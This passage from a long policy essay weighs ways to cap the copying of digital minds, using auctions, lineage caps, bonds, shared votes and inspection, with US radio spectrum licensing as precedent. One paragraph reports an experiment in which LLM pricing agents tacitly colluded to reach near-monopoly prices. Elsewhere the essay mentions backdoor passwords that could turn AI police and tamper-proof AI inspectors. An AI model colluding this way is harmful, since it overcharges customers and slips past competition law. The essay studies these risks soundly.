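The public might get much less if only one bidder had a good mind. Suppose the best rival's copies each do half as much work as the incumbent's. Each would earn $15,000 and cost $10,000 to run, so the rival would bid at most $5,000 for a permit. The incumbent could win every permit for slightly more than that and keep nearly $15,000 on each, or about $7.5 billion a year. Governments have faced similar problems in radio spectrum auctions.

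A looser cap would not necessarily lead to more copies. If the government gave the incumbent 800,000 permits, the incumbent would use 500,000 and leave the rest idle. If the government auctioned the permits instead, the incumbent might buy them all and do the same. With all 800,000 in use, the wage would be $18,000 and a permit would be worth $8,000. But the incumbent could afford to pay up to $12,500 each for all 800,000, because using only 500,000 would earn it $10 billion before the cost of the permits. To prevent this, the government could limit how many permits one owner can hold or take back unused ones.

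Some workers also gain when copies are scarce. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) compares competitive and monopolistic AI production in a model of the whole economy. The monopolist charges more and sells less AI, so fewer workers lose their tasks to it and wages fall less. Total output is also lower, which leaves less to share. One remedy Jackson and Kanik consider is capping the price at the competitive level. In the worked example, a cap of about $10,000 would restore the missing 500,000 copies, which an auction cannot do. They also found that when AI is just starting to replace workers, the monopolist's profits are too small to compensate them. A government that relied on permit revenue to compensate workers might have the same problem.

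### Could competition law keep the copies apart?

A competition authority could break up the monopoly by dividing the copies among separate owners and forbidding them to agree on prices. Suppose four owners each run the same mind, and each chooses the most profitable number of copies given what the others do. Each would run 200,000, for a total of 800,000 copies at $18,000, which is much closer to the result under free entry. But if the four limited their copies together, they could return to 500,000 copies and $30,000.

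They might manage this without an agreement. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee 2026), language models set prices for four competing firms over 200 rounds. The models were told to maximize long-run profit and could not communicate. When all four firms used Anthropic's Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72% for Google's Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Firms using OpenAI's GPT captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Competition law generally requires proof of an agreement, and these firms had not made one.

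Using different models didn't reliably reduce collusion either. Only a market of four firms, each using a different model, was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee used the cheapest version of each model, with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so the percentages could be quite different for the best agents of late 2026. But the experiment shows that separate ownership may not be enough to make copies of the same mind compete.

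Emulations with shared loyalties would be even harder to separate, because they would want to help one another no matter who employed them. Hanson expected each clan to negotiate wages as a single unit, and thought an em society would need strong policies against clan favouritism. An authority that looked only at who owned the firms could miss a monopoly run by one lineage across all of them. The authority would need to know which mind was doing the work in each firm, as it would to enforce a lineage cap.

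### A neighbour without a limit

Like Hanson, Shulman doubted that national limits on copying would last. He thought that if economies were doubling within weeks, a major advantage in productivity or growth could quickly give one country most of the world's economic and military power. Countries with strict rules would then drop them or fall under the influence of a country without them. How quickly this happened would depend on the type of cap. A country whose cap rose in step with the number of copies abroad would stay behind by a constant proportion, while under a fixed cap, ten doublings abroad would multiply the gap by about a thousand.

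He thought superorganisms would also have a military advantage. In his example, a country can destroy its enemy with a first strike, but retaliation will kill 90% of its own inhabitants. That would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival. A superorganism could replace the lost copies once it had built new hardware, and might treat the loss as ordinary deletion. Hanson's objections apply here too, because the example assumes that a whole country would share one set of values.

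Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines the economic side of this argument. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, an early lead keeps widening. But countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest on its own. It would first need more than half, and it would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which Forethought considers very difficult without a large, coordinated national effort. A small country that allowed unlimited copying of digital minds would therefore be unlikely to take over the world economy by itself.

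This weakens Shulman's prediction of conquest more than his prediction that limits will erode. A country can keep up by adopting its neighbour's technology, but if that technology consists of millions of cheap copies, the country will have to relax its cap to use them at home. It could instead buy the work of copies running abroad. Customers would then get the cheap service, but the cap would no longer protect local workers, and local newcomers would have fewer places than foreign ones.

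*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, simulates a leading and a following economy under thousands of different assumptions. The gap eventually closed in only about a fifth of runs. The leader became at least a hundred times richer within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly capital could adjust. These are not probabilities, because Sytsma chose very wide ranges for the inputs. One input determines whether a lead in AI widens by itself, and the lead does so across five eighths of that input's range.

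Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader is five times richer before trying to restrict the leader's chips and supply chains. A strong effort prevented 93% of the hundredfold gaps when a lead in AI did not widen by itself, but only 12% when it did. He did not model a follower that relaxes its own limits on copying, but the results suggest that a country that waited to see whether its cap was harmful might find out too late.

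In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shulman applied similar reasoning to proposals for a pause in AI development. If only the most cautious companies or countries paused, he said, influence would shift to those that didn't. He much preferred a binding agreement among all the great powers.

### Inspectors made from copies

As a remedy, Shulman's paper proposes a treaty that copies would enforce. Two countries that distrust each other, each governed by its own lineage, would send out joint teams made up of copies from both lineages. Each team would run inside an open-source program that protected it from tampering, and would check citizens and machines for violations. Each member would have its own way of raising an alarm. Messages would be short and public so that members could not use codes, and the team would regularly return to an earlier saved state so that it could not take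 military secrets home. If enough lineages joined, the system could grow into a single global authority.

Hanson's book describes police copies that work on the same principle. They study private information, report only violations of the law, and then end. This would make the searches he had discussed with Hughes less intrusive, since a business might object less to an inspector who could not remember its secrets.

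There could still be many inspectors. Shulman imagined as many as one for each of the other residents. In the worked example, an inspector for each of the 500,000 workers would use another $5 billion of hardware a year.

Shulman recognized that the same inspectors could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". A ruler could fill the army, bureaucracy and police with copies of one loyal mind and keep replacing them with fresh ones, so that their loyalty never changed. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar method, in which the makers of an AI that enforces a constitution would store the original in several places and reload it to carry out checks. If the constitution reserved copying for existing permit holders, the AI could keep newcomers out for as long as the stored originals lasted.

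In the 2024 interview, Shulman suggested that rival political groups should jointly audit the AIs that serve as police or soldiers, and that a large supermajority should approve the AIs' motives. He wanted these AIs to refuse illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. But he thought it would be very hard, with present methods, to confirm the loyalty of an AI that someone else had built. A hidden password could make it change sides, and a country with a lead in AI might refuse to let others examine its best models.

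Latecomers would have another reason to distrust the inspection teams, which under Shulman's plan consist of copies from the lineages already in the ruling coalition. If five lineages agreed to limit copying, their copies would decide whether a sixth was breaking the rules, and all five would earn more if the sixth stayed small.

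## Bostrom and Shulman's proposals: permits, bonds and shared votes

Ten years after his paper on superorganisms, Shulman returned to limits on copying with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), they asked what legal limits a society of humans and digital minds could fairly impose. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), they added to these ideas with a long list of claims, which they put forward "very tentatively" and did not officially endorse.

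Bostrom and Shulman's permits and bonds would protect the public budget. Shared votes and reduced political power for illegal copies would protect elections. Neither paper proposes limiting copying to keep markets open to latecomers, but permits and bonds would affect who can enter.

### Permits, bonds and the welfare budget

Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Some people would make far more children than they could support, and the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Societies would probably limit how fast anyone could reproduce. A government might issue a fixed number of permits or require prospective parents to post a bond, which is money set aside beforehand to cover the child's needs.

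Digital minds could put the same strain on a universal basic income. Suppose a country of 1 million humans has $24 billion a year to pay out, and a human needs $12,000 a year to live on while a digital mind needs $100. (The ratio of 120 to 1 matches an illustration in the 2020 paper, where the energy for one month of human life runs ten digital minds for a year.) If every human and digital mind receives the same amount, the payment drops below $12,000 once there are more than 1 million digital minds. If the government instead spends the money to support as many years of life as possible, nearly all of it goes to the digital minds.

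David Mathers objected, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries pay extra benefits to disabled people because they need more, and few people call this discrimination against everyone else. On the same principle, humans could get $12,000 each and digital minds $100, which in the example would leave enough money for 120 million digital minds instead of 1 million. This is a good reply to the claim that equality would push humans below subsistence, but it only postpones the shortage, because 1 million minds become 120 million in just under seven doublings.

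Mathers also noticed that the 2020 paper offers little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep than people. If each mind needed $10,000 of hardware a year, as in the cost example used for Hanson's uploads, the money left after paying the humans would support only 1.2 million digital minds. Expensive minds would multiply more slowly, but each would use more of the budget.

A quota caps the total number of copies, so it can give permit holders a monopoly profit, as in the example of Shulman's copy groups. A bond sets no cap, so a company that can afford bonds for a billion copies may make a billion. The bonds protect taxpayers but not the workers who compete with the copies.

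The size of the bond depends on how long a copy has a right to run. At $10,000 a year, hardware for fifty years costs $500,000, while hardware for a copy that its owner deletes after an hour costs little more than a dollar. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead owners to erase obsolete minds often and reuse their machines, and they suggest that an early death may be a serious deprivation for a mind that could have lived much longer. Unless the law also restricted deletion, a bond would give owners one more reason to delete copies early.

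### Who can afford a bond

A bond would usually cost a rich company less than a poor one. Suppose the bond must cover ten years of hardware, which comes to $100,000 per copy, and the deposit earns no interest. An incumbent that borrows at 4% would pay $4,000 a year per copy, while an entrant that borrows at 12% would pay $12,000. In the cost example, the average cost would rise from $10,100 to $14,100 for an incumbent with a million copies, and from $20,000 to $32,000 for an entrant with 10,000. The gap between them would grow from $9,900 to $17,900. If both could borrow at 4%, it would stay at $9,900.

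The timing of the law also matters. Shulman and Bostrom describe a bond that parents post before they create a child. If a government required the bond only for new copies, the incumbent's million existing copies would need none, and the gap would be $21,900. Hanson's lawyer would also find it harder to multiply, because each copy would have to raise $100,000 for its bond on top of the loan for its hardware.

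Insurance could replace the deposit. If one copy in twenty eventually needed support, a creator might pay a premium of about $5,000 per copy instead of setting aside $100,000. However, copies of one mind are likely to lose their jobs together, when a better mind arrives, so an insurer might have to support them all at once. The insurer would therefore probably charge large lineages more, which would help small newcomers.

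### One vote among 1,002

If one woman in a town of 1,000 citizens made 1,001 copies of herself and every copy could vote, she and her copies would have 1,002 votes against 999 for everyone else. If each copy cost $10,000 a year to run, running them all for polling day would cost about $27,000. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either regulate the creation of such minds or modify the rule of one person, one vote.

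One way to modify it is to make the creator of duplicates share her vote with them. The woman and her copies would then each have 1/1,002 of a vote, and the town would still have 1,000 votes. She would gain no voting power by copying herself, whether she was the first person in town to upload or the last. Hughes's suggestion of a legislative chamber that represents personalities would have a similar effect.

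But a political opponent could use vote-sharing against her by stealing her saved state and making a thousand copies, which would leave her with about a thousandth of a vote. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies from illegal mass-replication might get less political power than otherwise similar minds, to reduce the incentive for making them. If the stolen copies had no vote at all, the original would keep her full vote, but the copies would lose a right because of someone else's crime.

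Sharing one vote would also become harder to defend as the copies grew apart. After thirty years of separate lives, the 1,002 instances might disagree about everything but would still have only one vote among them, even though identical twins get one each.

The rule suits a person who copies herself better than a company that trains AI, because a company has no vote to share. A campaign could train 1,001 different minds that all favoured its candidate, none of them a duplicate of a voter. Shulman expects pressure to let such minds vote. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), he said that people will have many reasons to create AIs that demand legal and political equality. For example, some will want an imitation of a dead relative, and a faithful imitation of a person would expect that person's rights.

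### A cap for each lineage

Vote-sharing would prevent political lock-in, but one lineage could still take over a profession. A government could try to prevent that by limiting how many permits each lineage can hold, although neither paper suggests it. In the cost example, an incumbent that spends $100 million on training can supply 1,000,000 copies at an average cost of $10,100. Suppose customers want exactly that many copies, and the government caps each lineage at 100,000. Ten lineages could then meet the demand, but each would spread its $100 million training cost over only 100,000 copies, raising the average cost to $11,000, about 9% more.

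The extra money pays for nine more rounds of training, which cost $900 million altogether. Customers might still be better off, because an incumbent with no serious rival could charge far more than $11,000. The difference also shrinks if the training stays useful for several years.

| Cap per lineage | Lineages needed | Average cost if training lasts one year | Average cost if training lasts ten years |
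|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $10,100 | $10,010 |
| 100,000 | 10 | $11,000 | $10,100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | $20,000 | $11,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $110,000 | $20,000 |

A fairly loose cap therefore costs little, while a very tight one could make digital workers more expensive than the people they replaced.

The cap fails if one owner holds all ten lineages. That owner would spend $1 billion on training instead of $100 million, but could still set a single price for the whole profession and start a price war against any newcomer. Preventing this would also require a limit on how many lineages one owner can hold.

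Slightly altered copies are a cheaper way around the cap if they count as new lineages. Suppose it costs the owner $50,000 to retrain its digital lawyer just enough to qualify as a new lineage. Nine variants would cost $450,000, or 45 cents for each of its million copies. The profession would still consist of a million nearly identical lawyers, and the average cost would still be about $10,100.

### Deciding what counts as a copy

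Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact or almost exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. Luisa Rodriguez raised the same question when she interviewed the philosopher Jeff Sebo for 80,000 Hours in 2023, and also asked whether the original would own the copy. Whether copies count as separate people affects every rule discussed so far. If 1,002 instances are one person, they are entitled to one basic income and one vote. An owner might prefer to count them as one person when bonds are due but as 1,002 people when claiming government benefits.

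The law could group instances by descent, so that everything derived from one scan or one trained model belongs to one lineage. This rule is simple to apply when a company keeps its model private. But if several firms build on the same published model, they share a single allowance, and the first firm to fill the 100,000 places shuts the others out, creating the lock-in the cap was meant to prevent. The rule would also give a person scanned at thirty and again at fifty two lineages, even if she had barely changed.

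Grouping instances by similarity would catch the nine altered lawyers, but it would require a test of how alike two minds are, and a threshold. Copies that drifted past the threshold after years of different work might stop counting toward the cap, making room for new copies. Two models that rival firms had trained separately on much the same data might count as similar and have to share a cap.

Counting instances also doesn't account for how fast they run. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones, and they cite Hanson's estimate that doubling the speed would at first take about twice the hardware. An owner with 100,000 permits could run every copy at ten times the normal speed and get as much work done as a million copies at normal speed. Permits for a given amount of computing power would avoid this problem, if regulators could measure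 the computing power used.

A limit on how many copies run at once also doesn't limit how many an owner creates and deletes. If a new copy took each of the 100,000 places every hour, about 876 million minds would be created and deleted in a year. This turnover makes no difference to competitors, but it could matter a great deal to the copies.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, such as a reputation or intellectual property. They add that the law might have to restrict a single instance from selling the valuable knowledge it contains. Each copy of the digital lawyer has all the knowledge its owner spent $100 million to teach. If one copy could sell itself to a rival, nobody would pay for the training. But the restriction would also close off the cheapest way for a newcomer to get a well-trained mind.

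### Would people accept the same rule for themselves?

Shulman and Bostrom test such rules by imagining that humans could reproduce or duplicate themselves as easily as software. If people would find a restriction acceptable in that situation, a similar one may be acceptable for digital minds. The test is meant to expose rules that serve only human self-interest. For example, a quota for uploads would fail if humans in the imagined scenario could reproduce without limit.

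The test goes with a principle of equal status, which holds that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Mathers pointed out that this protects digital minds less than it appears to, since someone who believes that only biological brains can be conscious could accept the principle and still deny them any rights. Equal status also does not always require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman compare limits on digital reproduction to campaign finance laws, which restrict how billionaires may use a power that most people lack.

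Reproductive liberty is the main value weighing against these restrictions, and Shulman and Bostrom admit that the restrictions would infringe it if a government applied them to humans. This objection is strong when the state forbids an emulation from copying herself, but much weaker when it limits companies. In *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, Saad, who helped write the story of Emma, notes that some moral grounds for human reproductive rights do not extend to AI developers. He also argues that developers, like parents, would owe support to the minds they create, but would lack a parent's natural inclination to provide it. Protecting a mind may take far more resources than copying it, so he thinks the state's capacity to protect these minds would limit how many there should be.

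The test gives less support to a cap that is meant to help latecomers. Imagine a plumber who can duplicate himself. His duplicates earn their own living and share his one vote, so they cost taxpayers nothing and give him no extra influence over elections. Other plumbers would want a limit, but most people would find it odd for the law to decide how many plumbers one family may contain. Most people do accept competition laws that stop a single firm from controlling a trade, but these laws better support a cap on holdings than a limit on anyone's reproduction.

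One argument in the 2023 paper applies to the labour market. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is not enough protection when an unusually compliant mind can copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass", which is roughly what Hanson's willing lawyer does. They want regulation to prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives. If a good life cost more than bare hardware, such a rule would set a minimum for wages, and the least demanding workers could no longer drive out everyone else. Inspectors would then face the problem of secret copying, which Hanson raised with his example of John Smith's 10,000 copies.

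The blogger Zack Davis thinks this approach treats AIs too much like humans. In *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, he argues that people resent servitude because evolution gave them needs of their own, whereas the makers of an AI choose what it wants and therefore what it will consent to. He imagines propaganda bots that keep posting on social media after their candidate has lost. If training had shaped them entirely around posting, silencing them might hurt them far more than it would hurt a person, perhaps as much as suffocation would.

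The same reasoning applies to copying. A lineage trained to want copies above all else might suffer badly under a quota. Emma would welcome one, because her makers trained her to dread copying. A company could create a moral claim to more permits by training its agents to long for them. The analogy with human reproduction is little help here, because parents can't choose how strongly their children will want children.

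One of the two authors replied to Davis that the list was left over from an abandoned book project. He guessed that analogies work poorly in this area, but thought that reasoning from first principles might be even more prone to error, and he wanted to use both.

Davis's point also applies to humanity, the incumbent that Shulman and Bostrom most want to protect. They suggest that if digital minds made the world vastly richer, humans might be almost as well off with 0.01% of all resources as with everything. To keep that share safe, they consider creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it. Those minds would agree to the arrangement because their makers had chosen their preferences. Yet Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially any that could remove the will to reverse them, and creating an electorate designed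 never to question humanity's share would be such a choice.

### Inspecting private computers

A limit on copying is of little use if anyone can run extra copies in secret. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. Their other reasons are that an owner could imprison or torture a mind without anyone outside the machine noticing, and that stealing a piece of software might amount to kidnapping.

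To protect privacy, they suggest using digital inspectors that forget what they have seen, like those in Shulman's treaty plan.

This would stop secrets from leaking, but an emulation might still object to the search itself, because the inspector would have access to her thoughts. Sandberg has argued that emulations need strict privacy, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. He thought encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help. The same encryption could hide illegal copies, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that cryptography may make some things easier to conceal. A government may therefore have to choose between protecting an emulation from other people and making sure she has not been illegally copied.

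Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, objects that the people who enforce such protections would be no more trustworthy than the people they regulate. He is writing about the abuse of emulations, and considers licensing their creators, as some philosophers have proposed licensing parents. He expects interest groups to capture the licensing office, particularly if creating emulations brings money or prestige. He also cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing.

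The danger of capture is at least as great for copying permits. The incumbent in the cost example makes a profit of $4.9 billion a year, so it could afford to lobby heavily against new permits.

Chomanski would rely on competition instead. Emulations could hire a security agency for protection and switch to a rival if the service was bad. They could also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes by treating them well. Any single owner or regulator would have less power over an emulation that could leave.

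But she would have to pay for this, and in Hanson's forecast wages fall until many copies can afford little beyond their hardware. The agencies would also have no reason to look after people who had not yet uploaded, because those people would not be customers. Competition between governments could even make lock-in worse, if some attracted taxpayers by letting a lineage copy itself without limit. Chomanski acknowledges a similar danger, a "race to the bottom" in which jurisdictions define abuse more and more narrowly to attract research, and he is not sure how to solve it.

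### Preventing digital minds instead

In 2023 Bostrom and Shulman thought it was too early to call for government regulation, given how little anyone knew. They expected no significant regulation until AI came close to human-like personal assistants, and they preferred joint action to heavy burdens that one country or company took on alone.

Other writers want governments to act sooner and prevent the creation of digital minds altogether. They mean digital minds in the narrow sense, AI systems that matter morally for their own sake. Before 2026, *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* proposed that governments do this at least in the short and medium term. Bradley and Saad give a reason for caution, arguing that it would be extremely hard to keep such systems safe for humans without mistreating them.

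In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, took a similar position in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The declaration opposes legal personhood for AI and says that "AI systems should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". If every developer followed this, the problems of basic income and voting would disappear, because no AI would have a claim to either. Market lock-in would remain a problem, because a company could still fill a profession with a hundred million agents that felt nothing.

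A short critique, *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, guesses that the institute was worried about companies using AI to escape liability and about concentrated power. It recommends placing AI systems in legal structures that existing liability and antitrust law apply to. This remedy is more relevant to lock-in because antitrust law applies whether or not the software has feelings.

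A complete ban would be hard to define and enforce. Shulman said in the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that a strong precautionary rule would seem to end AI research as it now exists, because developers constantly start copies of their models and destroy them moments later. Saad warns in *Three kinds of digital minds governance* that a local ban might drive developers abroad, and that penalties might lead them to hide the signs of a mind. A reader replied to Saad that if digital minds are likely to have good lives, waiting to create them is a moral waste.

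Saad still favours prevention for now, but he thinks it can work without a ban. In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* (2026), he suggests taxing models according to how likely they are to have morally significant interests, and perhaps also how widely companies use them. He also considers liability for mistreatment, compulsory insurance, and licences with stricter conditions for models that show more signs of a mind. Developers might then choose designs that avoid those signs.

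Some of these measures would burden latecomers much more than others would. If every new model needed $10 million of tests, an incumbent with a million copies would pay $10 per copy, while an entrant with 10,000 would pay $1,000. A tax on each copy would cost both the same amount per copy.

Saad does not want prevention to last forever, and *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* lists conditions that might end it, such as agreement among experts about which systems have interests, or new institutions that can protect them. Another is abundant computing power, which would make it easier to give every mind enough to live on. But the ban would then end when machines are cheap, which is what worried Hanson. A government that lifted its ban at that point could start with a low lineage cap and raise it as other lineages arrived.

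## Radio spectrum: licences, auctions and caps on holdings

Governments have handed out limited permits before, including to early users who wanted to keep them. Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that carries broadcasts and mobile phone calls. Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so somebody has to decide who may transmit. In the early 1920s, American broadcasters could keep a frequency they had been the first to use. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) describes how Congress ended this in 1927 and had a commission give free licences to the applicants who would best serve "the public interest". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has issued the licences since 1934.

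The United States has since tried free permits for incumbents, lotteries, auctions, holdings caps and special help for newcomers.

### Coase's case for selling licences

Under the 1927 system, a newcomer had to ask the regulator for a frequency. Existing operators consistently opposed these requests, and the regulator rarely granted them, according to Essential Scholars (2023), a guide to the economist Ronald Coase.

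Coase (1959), in *The Federal Communications Commission*, argued that radio was no different from land. Two farmers can't plant different crops in the same field, and the market decides who gets it without a government hearing. Coase wanted the government to define what each licence allowed, sell it to the highest bidder and let the owner resell it. If trading was cheap, a frequency would end up with whoever could put it to the most valuable use, no matter who had it first. Coase noted that a student named Leo Herzel had proposed auctions eight years earlier.

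Tradable copying permits would help only those latecomers whose agents did better work than the incumbent's. Such a rival could offer more for a permit than the incumbent earned from it. A rival whose agents were only equally good could not outbid the incumbent, which would keep its permits and its lock-in.

### A licence for the telephone company

When mobile phones arrived, the FCC divided the country into 734 local markets and created two cellular licences in each. It reserved one for the local telephone company, and everyone else had to compete for the other. In many cities the telephone company opened its network while its future rivals were still competing for the second licence.

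This favoured incumbents but also limited them, because the telephone company could not hold both licences in its own market. Each market was therefore guaranteed one competitor to the telephone company, but got no others for about a decade. A government that gave half of all copying permits to the leading AI company and the other half to a single rival would get a similar result.

The FCC awarded the cellular licences in the first 30 markets through comparative hearings, in which officials ranked the applicants. According to RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses*, an official had reduced the procedure to a few criteria, mainly how much of the area each applicant would cover. The FCC still received nearly 200 applications, and most of the interest was in the licences closed to telephone companies. Hearings of all kinds took 720 days on average, the FCC (1999) told Congress. Two years is several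 generations of AI models, so a latecomer might win its copying permits after its agent had become obsolete.

### Lotteries, then auctions

The FCC still had more than 1,400 cellular licences to award when it asked Congress for permission to hold auctions. Congress allowed only lotteries, which the FCC used for cellular licences from 1984 to 1989. Each citizen could enter once per market. Applicants had to show that they could build and run a telephone system, but firms known as application mills sold them the engineering and financial documents they needed.

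The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for 1,408 licences, or about 280 for each. Hazlett estimates the wasted spending at $500 million to $1 billion, or $1,250 to $2,500 per application. He thinks the Treasury lost several times as much by giving the licences away. Many winners never intended to run a phone service and became millionaires by selling their licences, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Spectrum Auctions at the FCC*.

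A lottery is fair to newcomers in that they have the same chance as incumbents, but it mostly determines who gets the money from resale. The companies that can get the most value from the licences still end up with them, after buying them from the winners. If copying permits were worth $20,000 a year, as in the example of Shulman's copy groups, millions of people with no digital mind to copy would apply.

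Congress authorized auctions in 1993. The first began on 25 July 1994, with ten national licences for paging and similar services. It ended four days later, after 47 rounds of bidding, and raised $617 million. By April 1996, winning bids across all the auctions totalled more than $20 billion. Auctions took an average of 233 days from start to finish, compared with 412 for lotteries. The Congressional Budget Office judged auctions quicker, more efficient and cheaper to run than the older methods.

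Congress made two large exceptions. It did not let the FCC auction licences for ordinary television and radio stations, or auction renewals. The telephone companies therefore kept the cellular licences they had received for free, while newcomers had to pay for theirs.

### Why an incumbent may bid more than a licence is worth

Coase's argument assumes that each bid reflects how well the bidder would use the licence. An incumbent also has a reason to bid because any licence it buys can't go to a competitor.

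Suppose the only phone company in a town makes $10 million a year. If a rival gets a licence, competition will cut prices and each company will make $3 million a year. The rival will therefore bid up to $3 million a year for the licence. The incumbent would lose $7 million a year if the rival won, so it can outbid the rival even if it plans to leave the licence unused. Customers would gain from the rival's entry, but the auction doesn't count that gain because they don't bid.

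The more incumbents there are, the less each has to gain from keeping a newcomer out. Suppose two companies make $3 million each, and a third would reduce that to $1.5 million each. Each incumbent would pay up to $1.5 million to keep the third out, the same amount the newcomer would pay to enter. If three companies make $1.5 million each and a fourth would reduce that to $0.9 million, each incumbent would pay only up to $0.6 million to keep it out, while the newcomer would pay up to $0.9 million to enter. Each incumbent would also rather let the others pay to keep the newcomer out.

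It also gets weaker if many licences are for sale. If the town offered ten at once, and any one of them was enough to start a phone company, the single incumbent would have to outbid rivals for all ten, spending more than $30 million a year to protect $7 million. Bidding to exclude rivals is therefore most dangerous when one company dominates and permits are few, as might be the case in the first years of a copying cap.

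It is hard to prove from the bids alone that a company is buying spectrum to keep it from rivals. A phone company with more spectrum can carry more calls without building more towers, so a high bid may simply mean it has many customers. When the FCC reviews a purchase, it asks whether rivals or potential entrants would be unable to expand or enter, and whether their costs would rise so much that they competed less vigorously.

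### The 1994 cap

The FCC's simplest defence was a cap on holdings. From 1994, no company could hold more than 45 megahertz (MHz, a measure of the width of a frequency band) of the roughly 180 MHz of mobile phone spectrum in any area. It would therefore take at least four companies to hold all of it. The cellular incumbents already had 25 MHz each, so they could add at most 20 MHz.

Competition grew quickly. According to the FCC, by 1999 more than three quarters of the population lived in areas with at least five competing mobile operators. The average monthly bill fell from $61 in 1993 to $39 in 1998, and subscriptions rose from 16 million to over 69 million.

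These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the cap. Between 1994 and 1997 the FCC auctioned 120 MHz for a new generation of mobile services, when the cellular operators had only 50 MHz between them. Equipment was also getting better, and some of the fall in the average bill must have come from new customers who made fewer calls than the business users who had bought the first phones. The cap probably affected who got the new spectrum, since without it the two incumbents in each area could have tried to buy most of it.

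The FCC raised the limit to 55 MHz in 2001 and abolished it at the start of 2003, choosing instead to review each deal individually. Six operators had national networks at the time, and there are now three. Mergers account for the decline, and several of the largest would have been difficult or impossible under the old cap. But a national network is expensive, and some of the six might have failed if they had stayed independent.

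Caps may also reduce what the government earns. Fierce Network's *FCC tees up big auction for C-band ‘super band’* gives the totals for two recent auctions of similar frequencies. The C-band auction, which ended in 2021, had no cap and raised more than $80 billion for 280 MHz, or at least $286 million per MHz, with Verizon and AT&T spending the most. In the 3.45 GHz auction, which ended in January 2022, no bidder could take more than 40 of the 100 MHz in any area. That auction raised $21.8 billion, or $218 million per MHz, about a quarter less per MHz than the C-band auction.

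This is weak evidence that the cap was costly. Users of the 3.45 GHz band have to share it with others, which lowers its value, and the biggest bidders had just spent heavily on the C-band. A lower price also isn't necessarily bad for the public. In the example of the town, a cap that kept the incumbent out would cut the winning bid from a little over $3 million to whatever the second-best newcomer would pay, but customers would get a second phone company.

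### Small bidders with large backers

Congress also wanted small firms to win licences. In the mid-1990s the FCC reserved the C block, a quarter of the new mobile spectrum, for smaller businesses and let them pay in instalments. Hazlett's list of auction results shows that these businesses bid very differently from other bidders.

| Blocks | Who could bid | Auction ended | Spectrum | Winning bids | Bids per MHz |
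|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Large and small firms | March 1995 | 60 MHz | $7.0 billion | $117 million |
| C | Smaller firms, paying by instalments | May 1996 | 30 MHz | $9.3 billion | $309 million |
| D, E and F | D and E open to all, F for smaller firms | January 1997 | 30 MHz | $2.5 billion | $84 million |

(The first row leaves out three licences that the FCC awarded to pioneers without an auction, so it somewhat understates the value of those blocks.)

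The small firms bid more than twice as much per MHz as the large firms had a year earlier. The most likely reason is generous credit. A company that puts little money down can bid in the hope that licences will become more valuable, and go bankrupt if they don't.

The largest C-block bidder, NextWave, won licences for $4.7 billion, about half the total for the block, but failed to pay and went bankrupt. Silicon Flatirons (2018), a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado, summarizes what followed. The FCC repossessed the licences and auctioned them again while NextWave was still contesting the repossession in court. The Supreme Court eventually ruled that bankruptcy law protected NextWave and that it should have its licences back. NextWave returned some of them to the FCC in a settlement worth $5 billion and sold others to Verizon for $3 billion. The litigation lasted almost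 ten years, and part of the spectrum meant for newcomers went to Verizon, one of the biggest incumbents.

For the second auction, the FCC decided to let large carriers bid for some of the licences, as Gregson (2000) reported in *FCC opens re-auction to big firms*. The problem was that large carriers also held majority stakes in some of the small bidders. AT&T owned 80% of one winner, Alaska Native, and Cingular owned 85% of another, Salmon PCS.

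In 1997 the FCC reported that 484 of the 608 companies that had won licences by then were small firms or others entitled to special help, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. This figure may overstate newcomers' success, because it counts companies rather than the spectrum they won, and a company that wins a licence may never build a network.

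A programme to help small AI companies buy copying permits would face the same choice. If it let them pay later, some would bid speculatively and default, but demanding cash would favour the incumbent, as bonds do, because it can borrow more cheaply. Bidding credits, which take a percentage off a small firm's winning bid, would reduce both problems. The government would still have to find out who owned each bidder and, as with a lineage cap, whose model the bidder planned to run.

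### The reserve that AT&T bought nine years later

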